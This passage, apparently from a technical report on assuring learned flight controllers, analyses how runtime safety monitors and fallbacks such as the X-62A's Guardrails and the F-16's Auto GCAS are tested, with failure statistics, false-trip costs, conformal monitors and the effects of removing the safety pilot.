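Deliberately tripping a monitor once shows that it can detect at least one danger. This test is valuable and takes little effort, although the XQ-58A team could trigger the aircraft's automatic disable only at the real limits. The monitor may still miss other dangers. On the X-62A, for instance, a trip on angle of attack is little evidence that the sideslip limit works. Testers can check most thresholds on the ground by feeding the monitor false sensor values, and save the flights for recoveries that depend on the aircraft's real motion.

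### How Guardrails decides when to act

Singletary and colleagues give the most detailed public account of X-62A tests that deliberately created a need for the fallback. Their blending design, Guardrails, needs a mathematical model of the aircraft, a fallback manoeuvre, and a safety function h that is zero or positive whenever the aircraft is within its limits. For an altitude floor, h is the aircraft's height above the floor.

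Guardrails repeatedly predicts what would happen if the fallback took over now and flew for the next T seconds. It finds the smallest value of h along that path. It also checks with a second function, h_b, whether the aircraft would finish in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe indefinitely. The result is the smaller of the two values:

h_I = min{ h_b after T seconds, smallest h during those T seconds }

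If h_I is zero or positive, the aircraft can still escape. Calculating h_I in flight shows whether the aircraft is inside the safe set, so the whole set does not have to be mapped beforehand. The test may be too cautious, because another manoeuvre might recover the aircraft from a state where this one fails.

The fallback manoeuvre is a level turn through 180 degrees, to whichever side is shorter. It turns the aircraft away from a boundary on the map without changing its altitude, so the same manoeuvre works for both the boundary and the altitude limit. A level turn at bank angle φ requires a load factor of 1 ÷ cos φ, which is 2 g at 60 degrees and 3.9 g at 75 degrees.

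Guardrails then mixes the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command

where λ = e^(−β × max(0, h_I))

The constant β determines how early the fallback begins to take over. Far from any limit, λ is almost zero and the pilot flies normally. At the edge of the safe set λ is 1, and the fallback has full control.

In an invented example, an altitude floor has β set to 0.005 per foot. The pilot pushes the nose down to command 0 g, while the fallback commands 2 g. With a predicted margin of 1,000 feet, λ is 0.007 and the aircraft receives a command of almost exactly 0 g. With a margin of 200 feet, λ is 0.37 and the command is 0.74 g. With a margin of 20 feet, λ is 0.90 and the command is 1.8 g.

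Under this formula λ never quite reaches zero, so the fallback always contributes a little. Counting interventions therefore requires choosing a value of λ at which an intervention begins, and the count depends on that choice.

Singletary and colleagues prove that, in their model, an aircraft that starts inside the safe set stays there whatever the pilot commands. They handle the g limits more simply, by restricting commands to the permitted range.

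### The flights of September 2024

The team flew Guardrails five times at Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024 and completed all 14 planned test points. A human pilot flew the aircraft and tried to break the limits. The paper plots six runs, and the table groups them by the limits tested.

| Limits tested | What the pilot did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick, asking for far more than 4 g | The command stayed within the limits, but the measured g briefly exceeded them |
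| Floor of 18,700 feet and ceiling of 22,700 feet | Tried to climb through the ceiling, then to descend through the floor | The aircraft stayed between them but bobbed up and down near the limits |
| A boundary on the map (a geofence) | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft turned parallel to the boundary and stayed there, with the fallback almost fully in control |
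| Geofence and floor | Flew at both with the nose about five degrees down | The aircraft banked to about 60 degrees and pulled up; the run ended when the pilot took over |
| Geofence, floor and g | Made repeated attempts in two runs, one of them ten minutes long | The aircraft respected the geofence and the floor, but the measured g slightly exceeded its limits |

Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate and write that the protection kept the aircraft within every limit in all the tests, but they also show and discuss "small violations" in which the measured g exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. They limited only the commanded g and assumed that the aircraft's response would approach it smoothly without overshooting, but the real control system is more complicated and did overshoot.

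The 100% figure depends on how a violation is defined. If small excesses don't count, 14 successes in 14 test points give an upper limit of 19% on the chance of failure per test point, treating each as one independent demand. If any excess counts, three runs plotted in the paper had violations. Three failures in 14 would raise the upper limit to 47%, and there may have been more failures among the other test points.

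The overshoots were harmless because the 4 g limit was far below what an F-16 can withstand. The same error at a structural limit could damage the aircraft. The team suggests setting the command limit slightly lower, or using a better model of the response and limiting the measured g directly.

The bobbing near the altitude limits came instead from control shifting back and forth between the pilot and the fallback. As the pilot flew towards the limit, λ rose and the fallback moved the aircraft away. λ then fell, and the pilot's command took over again. A blend that gave the fallback more control near the limit would reduce the bobbing, but the team chose to leave the pilot some authority. Guardrails also began to act relatively far from the floor, which restricted the pilot more than necessary.

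The simplified model matters more for the claim of guaranteed safety. It treats the aircraft as a single point, assumes zero angle of attack and sideslip, and ignores wind and changes in airspeed. Yet the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some of the tests, and the team lists limits on pitch and angle of attack as future work. A wing's maximum lift is proportional to the square of speed, so an aircraft that has lost 30% of its speed can pull only about half as many g and may be unable to make the turn the model predicts.

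Wind could cause a similar error at a geofence. During a 30-second turn, a 50-knot wind towards the boundary would carry the aircraft about 2,500 feet closer to it than the model predicts. The team cites research in which protection based on very simple models worked on drones and walking robots, so there is some reason to expect the method to tolerate some error. The flights support that expectation only for the speeds, winds and manoeuvres they covered.

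### What the Guardrails flights support

The flights are good evidence that this method works on a full-size jet. Guardrails kept the aircraft within altitude limits and a geofence while a pilot tried to cross them, held it near those limits for long periods, and returned control when the pilot turned away. The plots also show how the protection behaved.

These flight tests are much weaker evidence for a low probability of failure on demand. The team averaged 2.8 test points per flight. If each test point produced one independent demand, and there were no violations under the chosen definition, it would take 107 flights to reach 299 demands. Repeated attempts during one run may add useful demands, but they would not be independent.

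The paper's introduction describes Guardrails as supervising both human pilots and AI-based controllers, but only a human flew the tests. A network could reverse its command on every control cycle, while a pilot needs a noticeable fraction of a second to reverse the stick. A network might also keep pressing against a limit much longer than a person would. The 14 test points with a human can't establish whether the guarantee covers every possible controller, because that depends on the proof and its assumptions.

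A reviewer could therefore cite these flights to support using Guardrails in a first test with a learned controller, as long as the test has a safety pilot and generous margins. The flights would not justify removing the pilot or the margins.

### The ground-collision system in service

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) saved the student pilot over Arizona in 2016. Unlike the Guardrails flights, it has a long record of unplanned demands. It compares the path of a possible recovery with a stored map of the terrain. If the path is about to touch the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls 5 g. The pilot can override it.

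Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that test pilots deliberately triggered the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system by diving at the ground at many different dive and bank angles. They made 103 test flights before the research team handed over its work in 2010. The Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014, and it saved two pilots within four months.

The number of credited saves has grown over time. AFRL counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020, and AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the highest count, 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, and lists the system as installed on more than 600 of the Air Force's F-16s.

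None of these sources gives the hours flown with the system, so estimating the demand rate requires an assumption. If 600 aircraft each flew 200 hours a year from September 2014 to July 2020, they flew about 700,000 hours. This probably overstates the hours flown with the system, because the Air Force fitted it to the aircraft gradually. Ten saves in 700,000 hours would be one every 70,000 hours. At that rate, the fleet would need about 170 years to experience 299 demands.

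Twelve saves without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the probability of failure on demand is below 22%. Showing that it is below 2% would take 149 demands without a failure. AFRL's claim that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from flying a controllable aircraft into the ground must therefore rest on other evidence. The laboratory doesn't explain the 98% figure, which may come from replaying past accidents in a simulator.

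Crediting the system with a save also means judging what would have happened without it, and the pilot sometimes contributes to the recovery. In the first save, the pilot pulled back on the stick during the recovery, reached 7 g, and levelled off roughly 1,300 feet higher than the system would have alone. The Arizona student also woke up in time to add to the pull. Both incidents placed real demands on the monitor, but neither recovery tested the fallback entirely on its own.

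### Accidents that it did not prevent

The list of saves has to be weighed against the accidents, and each accident has to be examined separately. An F-16 that crashed in South Korea in May 2023 had Auto GCAS on board. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024) describes the official investigation, which found that the aircraft partly lost electrical power eleven seconds after take-off. In less than half a minute, the pilot lost the inertial navigation system, Auto GCAS and the horizon lines on the main display, and the remaining instruments gave conflicting readings. Disoriented in cloud, the pilot ejected at 710 feet.

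One fault disoriented the pilot and disabled the protection against disorientation. A reviewer assessing how well the whole aircraft is protected should count this as a failure on demand. With the 12 saves, that makes one failure in 13 demands and raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 22% to 32%.

A second crash off South Korea, in December 2023, is harder to classify. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea* (2024), the combined GPS and inertial navigation unit failed in cloud, and the backup attitude indicator was also faulty. Auto GCAS uses GPS and inertial data, so it may have been unavailable, but the article does not mention Auto GCAS. Counting this crash would make two failures in 14, with an upper limit of 39% on the failure rate.

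By contrast, the crash that killed a pilot in the Thunderbirds display team in April 2018 was not a failure of the system, because the team's aircraft did not have it, according to an Air Force statement quoted in the pilots' forum thread *Nellis F-16 Thunderbird crash* (Hopefulflyer389, raimius and precontact, 2018). The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* found that the pilot lost consciousness at more than 8 g in a descending half-loop. He stopped controlling the aircraft about 3,500 feet above the ground, in a 68-degree dive, and it crashed six seconds later. This looks like the kind of accident the system was built to prevent.

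A Taiwanese F-16V that crashed into the sea in January 2026 also lacked Auto GCAS, which limits what can be learned from the crash. 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) reports that Taiwan then asked the US Air Force to speed up installation of the system, and that the new software went into testing in July. Neither this crash nor the Thunderbirds crash counts as a failure on demand, but both belong in an estimate of how many accidents the system prevents across a whole air force, because that number depends on how many aircraft have it.

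The record will soon include more aircraft. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel will fit Auto GCAS to its F-16s, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports similar plans for two types of US Navy jet. Reviewers should keep separate counts for aircraft with different flight controls and recovery manoeuvres.

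### The cost of false trips

Earlier attempts to stop F-16s from hitting the ground failed partly because of false alarms. Amy Burns, who managed the collision-avoidance work at AFRL, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the aircraft had carried six different warning systems without any change in the accident rate per flight hour. Warnings couldn't help an unconscious pilot, and they often came too early, so pilots ignored them or switched the systems off.

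Pilots call an unwanted intervention a "nuisance". *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) applies the term to premature interventions as well as false alarms, and describes both as disrupting the pilot's work and trust in the system. The term is therefore slightly broader than "false trip". For example, an aircraft diving at a target is on course to hit the ground, but an alert pilot who is about to pull up doesn't need help, so an intervention would be a nuisance.

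Hobbs and colleagues describe a 1995 study in which pilots flew recoveries and rated the timing, their own anxiety and the aggressiveness of the manoeuvre. The study measured the time available, which is how much longer the system could wait before its recovery would just scrape the ground. It led to a limit of 1.5 seconds. Engineers regard interventions with less than 1.5 seconds available as nuisance-free because an alert pilot would already have acted.

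Burns's team designed the system to act with between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds available. *In the Seat With AGCAS* (Jaros, 2016) reports that the jet was in a dive of about 55 degrees at 652 knots when the system took over from the Arizona student. At that speed and angle, it was losing about 900 feet of height every second. Waiting until 0.25 seconds remained instead of 1.5 would have used about 1,100 feet and left only about 225 feet for errors in the map, the navigation or the predicted recovery.

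*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. A hypothetical comparison shows why. One monitor catches 99% of threats, but its false trips annoy pilots so much that they switch it off on a fifth of flights. If threats are equally common on all flights, it prevents 79% of accidents. A second monitor acts later and catches only 95% of threats, but it prevents 95% of accidents because pilots never switch it off.

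The engineers did not eliminate false trips, or nuisance recoveries. A pilot in the Air Force's 422nd test squadron told Jaros that its pilots had three in 1,000 flying hours, and that pilots had complained about interventions during strafing, when an aircraft dives to fire its gun at the ground. This is one person's account, but if the whole fleet had the same rate, and one save every 70,000 hours as in the earlier illustration, there would be about 210 nuisance recoveries for every save.

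The true ratio may be much lower, because test squadrons fly unusual manoeuvres. Still, when real danger is rare, even a good monitor will produce mostly false trips. So 200 trips in service could include only one demand, while 200 trips in a programme of deliberate dives might all be demands. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* describes how engineers have changed the system's predicted path, recovery and altitude margins since 2010 to widen its protection and reduce nuisance trips.

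An unnecessary recovery can also be dangerous. An aircraft that suddenly pulls up in close formation may hit another. For this reason, the companion system for avoiding midair collisions can choose among nine manoeuvres, including pushing the nose down and holding the controls still.

False trips might lead people to switch off a learned controller's monitor. Each one ends a test point, and a team that has lost a morning's work to them will be tempted to widen the monitor's limits. In combat, an unnecessary recovery could interrupt an attack or make the aircraft easy to predict. Reviewers should ask for the false-trip rate along with the probability of failure on demand, because engineers can nearly always improve one by making the other worse.

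### Whether provoked demands resemble natural ones

Testers might provoke 299 demands in 50 flights rather than wait decades for natural ones, but they choose the conditions. The aircraft is usually healthy, the weather good and the pilot alert, and the "ground" may be an imaginary floor thousands of feet up. Natural demands often have a cause, such as a failed power supply, that also makes recovery harder.

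To check the ground-collision avoidance system, test pilots dived at the ground from many angles, and the system later recovered an unconscious student pilot's aircraft from a steep, very fast dive. The test dives seem to have been a good guide to the geometry of the recovery. But no number of dives in a healthy aircraft could have revealed what happened over South Korea in May 2023.

In an invented example, a team tests a fallback on 299 demands in healthy aircraft without a failure and concludes that the probability of failure is below 1%. In service, one demand in ten follows an electrical or sensor fault, and the fallback fails in half of those cases. The overall probability of failure is then up to 6%. Most of it comes from conditions the team never tested, so another 299 demands in healthy aircraft would barely change the estimate.

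Deliberately triggering a fallback can also test it harder than natural events do. The Guardrails pilot repeatedly tried to exceed the limits, for minutes at a time, whereas an unconscious pilot doesn't resist the recovery. A fallback's success against a pilot trying to defeat it is good evidence that it can handle milder commands near the same limits.

The most useful deliberate tests of the fallback would reproduce the learned controller's mistakes. Engineers could take the commands it gave before genuine activations of the fallback, in flight or in simulation, and replay them in the air with larger safety margins. They could also search the simulator for commands that bring the aircraft to a limit unusually fast, or to two limits at once. Some tests should introduce faults, such as a frozen altitude reading or a delayed signal, in conditions where the safety pilot can still recover.

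The team should then compare the conditions at provoked and natural takeovers, including speed, attitude, distance from the limit and sensor health. If most natural takeovers begin in fast rolling dives and most provoked ones in gentle descents, the 299 demands have tested the fallback on a different problem from the one it usually faces. With few natural takeovers the comparison will be rough, but even three or four outside the tested range are a reason to fly more tests there.

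## From test flights to operational use

A clean record from a test range is evidence about operational use only where test and operational conditions overlap. To find the overlap, reviewers have to compare the test conditions with the operational profile, which is the mix of conditions met in real use. Programmes have published parts of their test conditions but seldom publish an operational profile. Reviewers can estimate much of the profile from the records of crewed aircraft that do similar work.

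### The conditions flown so far

The X-62A's dogfights had to stop if the aircraft dropped below 10,000 feet or came within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. These are two of the "knock-it-off" criteria given in Shield AI's case study, *Autonomy for the World*. Shield AI was one of the companies that supplied agents for Air Combat Evolution (ACE).

The altitude floor left a lot of room for error. The ground at Edwards Air Force Base is about 2,300 feet above sea level. If the team measured the floor from sea level, an aircraft that reached it in a 45-degree dive at 400 knots would still have had about 16 seconds before hitting the ground, compared with about two seconds in the same dive from 1,000 feet above the ground.

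How much protection the spacing rule gives depends on how the aircraft approach each other. In a tail chase with 50 knots of overtake, an aircraft takes about 12 seconds to cover 1,000 feet. Two jets closing nose to nose at 1,200 miles per hour cover it in less than 0.6 seconds. KSL's *An AI-controlled fighter jet took the Air Force leader*, an Associated Press report of a flight in May 2024, describes the X-62A and a crewed F-16 racing within 1,000 feet of each other. Taken literally, that would have broken the rule. The reporter probably rounded the figure, but only the measured closest approach could show whether the aircraft broke the rule. Shield AI calls "near-zero safety violations" a top priority but doesn't say how many occurred.

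The opponents were limited too. ACE's opponents in December 2022 were simulated, as were the missiles that Have Remy's agents evaded in 2025. ACE's later opponents were real F-16s, but their pilots presumably kept to the same spacing rule, which an enemy would not do. Have Remy's crews flew the take-offs and landings themselves, so the project has no record of a learned controller doing either.

In his interview with The Air Current, Gray rated every flight test "low risk". That rating depends on the altitude floor, the spacing, the safety trips and the safety pilot on board, and it no longer applies if an operator removes any of them. It also suggests that the test conditions were mild, and that the programme has probably not yet flown its agents in icing, between hills at night, or with a damaged wing.

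The plan for Have Leash, a hypothetical formation-flight test analysed by Hobbs and colleagues, shows how test rules limit the conditions a flight-test record covers. The plan restricts flights to daylight and good visibility. It also requires the safety pilot to take over if another aircraft comes close, and to keep control until the traffic has moved away. If conditions differ from those the planners foresaw, the pilots take control and end the test. The lead pilot flies a planned manoeuvre and stays within agreed limits on deviating from it. The team scripts some of the preplanned scenarios, and in some tests of the protection the primary controller also follows a script.

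Scripting a test flight is sensible because it makes the test repeatable and lets engineers compare it with the simulation. But under the test rules, the learned controller is switched off whenever something unusual happens, so even a thousand such flights would include almost no unusual events with that controller in control.

### Comparing the tests with the operational profile

Hobbs and colleagues also drew up a useful checklist from interviews with people involved in such tests. It lists 14 "common cause scenarios", conditions that could lead to one or more hazards. They include icing, flying through another jet's wake, loss of GPS, loss of communications, loss of sensing, and a pilot who is distracted, overloaded or disoriented. Loss of GPS could bring the aircraft too close to another or take it out of its permitted airspace. A malicious actor who gained control of the aircraft could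 cause all six hazards in the analysis.

The table compares the published test conditions with conditions that an aircraft might meet in service.

| Condition | In the tests | In operational use |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Daylight and good visibility in the Have Leash plan; weather on the actual flights mostly not published | Night, cloud, icing, strong wind |
| Altitude | Floor of 10,000 feet in the dogfights | Low flying over hills, take-off and landing |
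| Traffic | Usually one opponent or target, real or simulated | Several friendly and hostile aircraft, civilian flights |
| Sensors | Mostly simulated target data before 2026, then a live infrared sensor | Dirty, misaligned or failed sensors, decoys |
| Communications | Good links, apart from Saab's tests with command data cut off | Jamming, delays, lost links |
| Faults | No deliberate fault tests reported on the jets flown since 2022 | Electrical failures, battle damage |
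| Adversaries | Simulated missiles and opponents, crewed jets under safety rules | Opponents who deceive, jam and shoot |
| Crew | Test pilots briefed on the software | Busy or tired squadron pilots, or nobody on board |
| Maintenance | On the X-62A, one aircraft with its engineers close by | Many aircraft of different ages, repaired by different teams |

Reviewers can mark each operational condition as flown, only simulated, only analysed or untested, and estimate the share of operational flights that would encounter it. Weather archives and maintenance logs give reasonable estimates for some conditions. Conditions involving adversaries are much harder to assess. In DARPA's announcement of the first AI-controlled VENOM flights, Valpiani said that many hard questions remained about how combat AI would perform in the "extreme fog and friction" of war.

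Conditions also combine, and if each of the nine rows had only three levels, such as clear, cloudy and icing, there would be 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations, far too many to fly. A well-chosen set of 27 flights could include every pair of levels from different rows, because each flight covers 36 pairs. Those flights would catch a problem that occurs only when there is both cloud and a failed sensor, but they might miss one that occurs only when the pilot is also tired.

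### Failure probability as a weighted sum

Once reviewers have divided the operational profile into conditions, they can write the overall probability of failure per flight as

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here w is the share of operational flights flown in a given condition, and p is the probability that a flight in that condition ends in failure. The shares add up to 1.

Suppose, for illustration, that a programme has made 21 clean flights, as many as ACE, in conditions that account for 95% of operational flights. Nobody has flown in the conditions that make up the other 5%. The clean flights give a 95% upper limit of 13.3% on failure in the conditions flown. They rule out nothing in the others, so the worst case there is certain failure:

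0.95 × 0.133 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.176, or about 18%

More flights in the old conditions reduce only the first term.

| Clean flights in the old conditions | Worst-case limit for operational use |
|---|---|
| 21 | 18% |
| 59 | 9.7% |
| 299 | 5.9% |
| 3,000 | 5.1% |
| Any larger number | Never below 5% |

A single clean flight in the missing conditions would show that failure there is not certain, and would lower the limit from 18% to about 13%. Achieving the same reduction in the old conditions would take about 15 more clean flights. The 13% limit is the highest weighted sum of the failure probabilities in the old and missing conditions, among all pairs that would produce 22 clean flights at least 5% of the time.

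This is a good argument for spreading test flights across conditions, but it treats the missing 5% as one condition. If that 5% consists of icing, jamming and electrical faults, a flight through ice provides no evidence about jamming.

Few people believe that an aircraft is certain to fail in conditions it has not flown in, and engineers may have good grounds for assuming a lower probability. If they can defend a limit of 20%, the missing conditions add one percentage point instead of five. The dispute is then about the 20%, which engineers have to support with evidence from analysis, simulation or similar aircraft, because the test flights did not cover those conditions.

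Rare conditions can still account for most failures. In another invented example, an aircraft fails on one flight in 10,000 in familiar conditions and one in 50 in unfamiliar conditions, which make up 5% of its flights. It fails on about one flight in 900 overall, and 91% of the failures happen in unfamiliar conditions. A test team that flew only in familiar conditions could fly for years without discovering the main source of failures.

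The formula also assumes that each condition's share is fixed, which is reasonable for icing but not for conditions an adversary can create, such as GPS jamming. An opponent who learns that the aircraft flies badly without GPS will jam it more often. If jamming raised the share of unfamiliar conditions in the last example from 5% to 30%, the overall failure rate would rise more than fivefold with no change in the aircraft. For conditions that an adversary can create, reviewers should check the failure probability in each one as well as the weighted average.

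### Reasons to expect the results to carry over

Engineers have several reasons to expect some test-flight results to transfer to conditions outside the tests. The worst-case calculation is therefore too strict, because it assumes that test flights provide no information about those conditions.

Programmes usually approach flight in steps. Shield AI tests its agents in digital simulations, then with real aircraft hardware on the ground, and only then in supervised flight. Its benchmarks for flight readiness included killing the opponent in more than 90% of offensive fights and being killed in fewer than 10% of defensive ones. Have Leash would start with a lead aircraft simulated by computer, or flown by a person in a ground simulator, before putting two real aircraft in the air.

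*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* describes a similar sequence for a small drone. After tests against virtual targets, the learned controller intercepted a second drone that flew a rectangular route at 90 metres while its pilot added evasive turns.

When each step changes only a few things, engineers can usually tell what caused a surprise. But the published test sequences all end with supervised flights on a range. Moving from there to a war would change the weather, opponents, crew and maintenance all at once, which would make a failure much harder to diagnose.

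Simulation has also predicted much of what happened in flight, which is another reason for confidence. Lockheed Martin reports "robust sim-to-real transfer" for Have Remy, whose agents trained on billions of simulated missions. Its engineers could also recreate in simulation the behaviour they had seen in flight. This is useful for debugging, but reproducing known behaviour is easier than predicting it.

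The drone interceptor is better evidence because its team published the model's errors. In the last of three flights made to measure the aircraft's aerodynamics, the model's R² (1 is a perfect fit) was about 0.8 for lift but only 0.1 for side force. The team called the results "good enough" because training would vary the aircraft's parameters by up to 30%. The controller then flew much as it had in simulation, so varying the parameters in training can evidently make up for a rather crude model.

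Varying a simulator's parameters can't make up for something the simulator omits. In the simulator, the chance of detecting a target in the camera's view depended on distance, falling to about 40% at 150 metres. In flight, the detector had particular trouble when it viewed the target from behind, as a thin shape against a cluttered background. The simulator's detection formula had no term for the background, so changing its parameters could not have prepared the controller for clutter. Telemetry also reached the controller more slowly in flight than in training.

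Selecting the best controllers makes transfer from simulation to flight look better than it is. The interceptor team trained more than 120 controllers and discusses only the one that succeeded in real flight. Even that one had not finished its ten-stage training course, because it could not reach the 75% interception rate required at the eighth stage. Have Remy's team also chose its agents from dozens based on their performance in simulators. An agent may score well partly by exploiting the simulator's errors, so the chosen agents will tend to perform worse in flight than in simulation.

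The X-62A programmes also found differences between simulator and aircraft. An official from the Air Force Research Laboratory's own air-combat programme said it was critical to fly the agents to check those differences. Gray told the Associated Press that "it's all guesswork" until an agent actually flies.

Shield AI gives the clearest example of a difference that affected safety. During early flights, pilots noticed that the agent closed on its opponent too aggressively when trying to fire its gun. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied closing speed to distance, and engineers built it into the training. According to the company, precision and safety improved immediately. Experienced pilots in the cockpit had found a problem that simulation and ground testing missed. An uncrewed programme might have found it later, perhaps from a near miss.

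X-62A teams also feed flight data back into the simulator, which should make it more accurate for the speeds, altitudes and manoeuvres flown. Its accuracy would improve much less for low-level flight in heavy rain.

In the live sensor tests of 2026, the agent worked from live infrared data instead of simulated target data, which removed one of the largest differences between the test range and real use. The data came from an operational sensor, and Lockheed Martin describes the data as mirroring what pilots will face in combat, but the target was a T-38 trainer taking part in the test. An enemy could use flares or fly into cloud, which blocks much of the infrared signal. Kohler reports that the next upgrade adds a radar and modern data links, so the 27 intercepts will be only indirect evidence about an agent that uses them.

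Finally, an F-16 at the same weight, speed and air density will respond to its controls in the same way over a war zone as over California, so results about turning, climbing and recovering should transfer well. Engineers can calculate the effect of altitude. Air at sea level is about 35% denser than at 10,000 feet, so a wing at the same true airspeed and angle of attack produces about 35% more lift. Conventional flight-control software already allows for this, which helps a learned controller that commands g rather than control-surface positions. Weapons and damage also change how the aircraft responds. Physics is much less useful for predicting what an opponent will do or how well a detector will work against an unfamiliar background.

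The case for applying flight-test results to operational use is therefore strong for an aircraft's handling and weak for perception and combat. In the weighted sum, a reviewer might accept a low failure limit for a tested turn flown at a slightly lower altitude but still assume the worst case for a jammed sensor.

### Monitors that learn from data

The match between test and service also matters if engineers calibrate the monitor itself on data. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, built such a monitor to warn test pilots before a manoeuvre became unsafe. They used conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past examples to limit how often a prediction will be wrong.

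The simulation tests of the monitor used a simple linear model of an aircraft, supplied by members of the Air Force Test Pilot School. The model tracked sideslip, roll rate and yaw rate. Its coefficients varied from run to run to represent an aircraft whose exact behaviour is not yet known. In each run, a simulated pilot pushed the rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second. A run became unsafe if the sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g, and the monitor had to warn at least 0.25 seconds before that.

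The monitor takes the last three readings, spaced 0.05 seconds apart, and predicts the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead. It then measures the distance from that prediction to the nearest example from an unsafe run and to the nearest from a safe one. The score is the difference between the squared distances, and a low score means danger.

The team calibrated the warning threshold on 50 unsafe runs. To keep the miss rate at or below 10%, the method sets the threshold at the 46th lowest of the 50 scores. If a new unsafe run comes from the same population, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 positions below, between and above the old ones. It triggers a warning in 46 of those positions, so the chance of a miss is 5 in 51, or 9.8%.

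Feldman and colleagues calibrated the monitor on ten separate sets of 50 unsafe runs and tested it on 500 new runs. The miss rate stayed within the chosen limit, as the theory predicted. The monitor gave fewer false warnings than all but one of the alternatives. That one checked whether the predicted sideways acceleration was near 0.5 g. Such a check is possible only when engineers can write the limit down, and the learned monitor is meant for limits they cannot easily express.

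The results have limits even within the simulation. With 50 unsafe examples, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1 in 51, or about 2%. Guaranteeing 0.1% would take 999 unsafe examples, which engineers can generate in a simulator but would not want to collect in the air. The warning also goes to a human, and a quarter of a second is roughly what a person needs to react to a simple signal, so an automatic fallback could make better use of the time.

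The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the new flight and the calibration flights would be equally likely in any order, as if all had come from the same source. Feldman and colleagues meet this condition by drawing the test aircraft's coefficients from the same range as the calibration aircraft's. A real aircraft might have a coefficient outside that range or behave in ways that a linear model can't represent.

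The 2024 survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* identifies the gap between simulation and reality as one source of such mismatches. Some versions of the method tolerate a limited difference between calibration and deployment. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023), whose cases include an F-16 simulator, and *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) both assume an upper limit on that difference and make the monitor more cautious to match.

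As a simplified example, suppose that no event's probability differs by more than five percentage points between the unsafe calibration runs and the unsafe flights in service. A monitor calibrated to miss 10% of unsafe flights could then miss up to 15% in service. To keep the limit at 10%, engineers would calibrate it for 5%, which moves the threshold from the 46th score to the 49th and produces more false warnings. If the difference could be nine points, they would have to calibrate for 1%, which requires more than 50 examples.

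Engineers have to supply the limit on the difference between test flights and operational use themselves, and they can't measure it for conditions nobody has flown. The difference may also be larger than they expect, because the miss rate applies only to dangerous flights. If unfamiliar conditions made up 5% of all flights but half of the dangerous ones, the monitor could in the worst case miss more than half of all threats. A reviewer should therefore ask where the unsafe calibration examples came from before relying on the promised rate.

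### Removing the safety pilot

Learned controllers have already flown at least one uncrewed jet, the XQ-58A. According to KSL, the US Air Force was planning in 2024 for more than 1,000 uncrewed aircraft that used AI, with the first operating by 2028. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) describes an F-22 pilot giving high-level directives to an uncrewed jet built by Anduril. The FQ-44's software may not be learned, but the flight illustrates how the human's job changes from flying the jet to assigning it tasks. A pilot doing this from another cockpit is poorly placed to notice that the uncrewed jet is about to exceed a sideslip limit.

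A safety pilot does more than disengage the autonomy. In Have Leash, the envelope monitor covers only the aircraft's own motion, so the pilot is the sole backup to the module that guards separation and airspace. The pilot also watches for breaches of "soft" constraints, which the automatic systems do not enforce. One of these limits the closing speed on the lead aircraft to less than 10 feet per second when it is between 100 and 300 feet away. The plan also relies on the pilots and ground crew to recognise conditions that the planners did not foresee. Without a pilot on board, designers have to assign each of these jobs to software or to someone on the ground, or leave it undone.

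A hypothetical example shows how much a flight-test record may depend on the pilot. An aircraft needs its protection 60 times and is never harmed. If those demands were independent, the upper limit on the failure rate is 5% for the automatic systems and the pilot together. Reviewers then find that the automatic systems failed three times and the pilot had to step in. For the automatic systems alone, the observed failure rate is 5% and the upper limit is about 12%. These higher figures would apply to the uncrewed version.

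A remote pilot, as on the XQ-58A, can do some of what an onboard pilot does, but depends on a radio link. If the automatic protection fails on 5% of demands and an onboard pilot would rescue the aircraft in 90% of those cases, the combined failure rate is 0.5%. If a remote pilot is just as skilled but the link is down in a fifth of the emergencies, the rate rises to 1.4%. The actual rate could be higher, since jamming or an electrical fault might both cause the emergency and disable the link.

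In operational use, the automatic fallback also has to finish the recovery by itself. On the X-62A the pilot completes it, and the XQ-58A only flies straight and level until the remote pilot takes over. Flying straight and level works well high above a test range, but in a valley or under missile attack it could lead to the loss of the aircraft. An operational aircraft needs several fallbacks and a reliable way to choose between them.

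Removing the pilot has safety benefits too. Nobody on board can die, lose consciousness in a turn or misread an instrument, so an air force may reasonably accept more crashes. People on the ground and in nearby aircraft are still at risk, though. Designers may also permit harder turns when there is no pilot on board, which would take the aircraft into conditions that the crewed tests never covered.

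Test teams could learn much of what they need while a pilot is still on board. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory praised crewed aircraft as stand-ins for uncrewed ones, and test flights could reproduce uncrewed operation quite closely. At a safe height, the safety pilot would let the automatic protection act first and intervene only if the aircraft reached a second, wider limit. On other flights, a remote operator would handle emergencies with the displays, delays and lost links expected in service. The team would count every intervention by the pilot on board as a failure of the uncrewed design, even if the aircraft was never in danger of crashing.

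## From one learned controller to a more capable one

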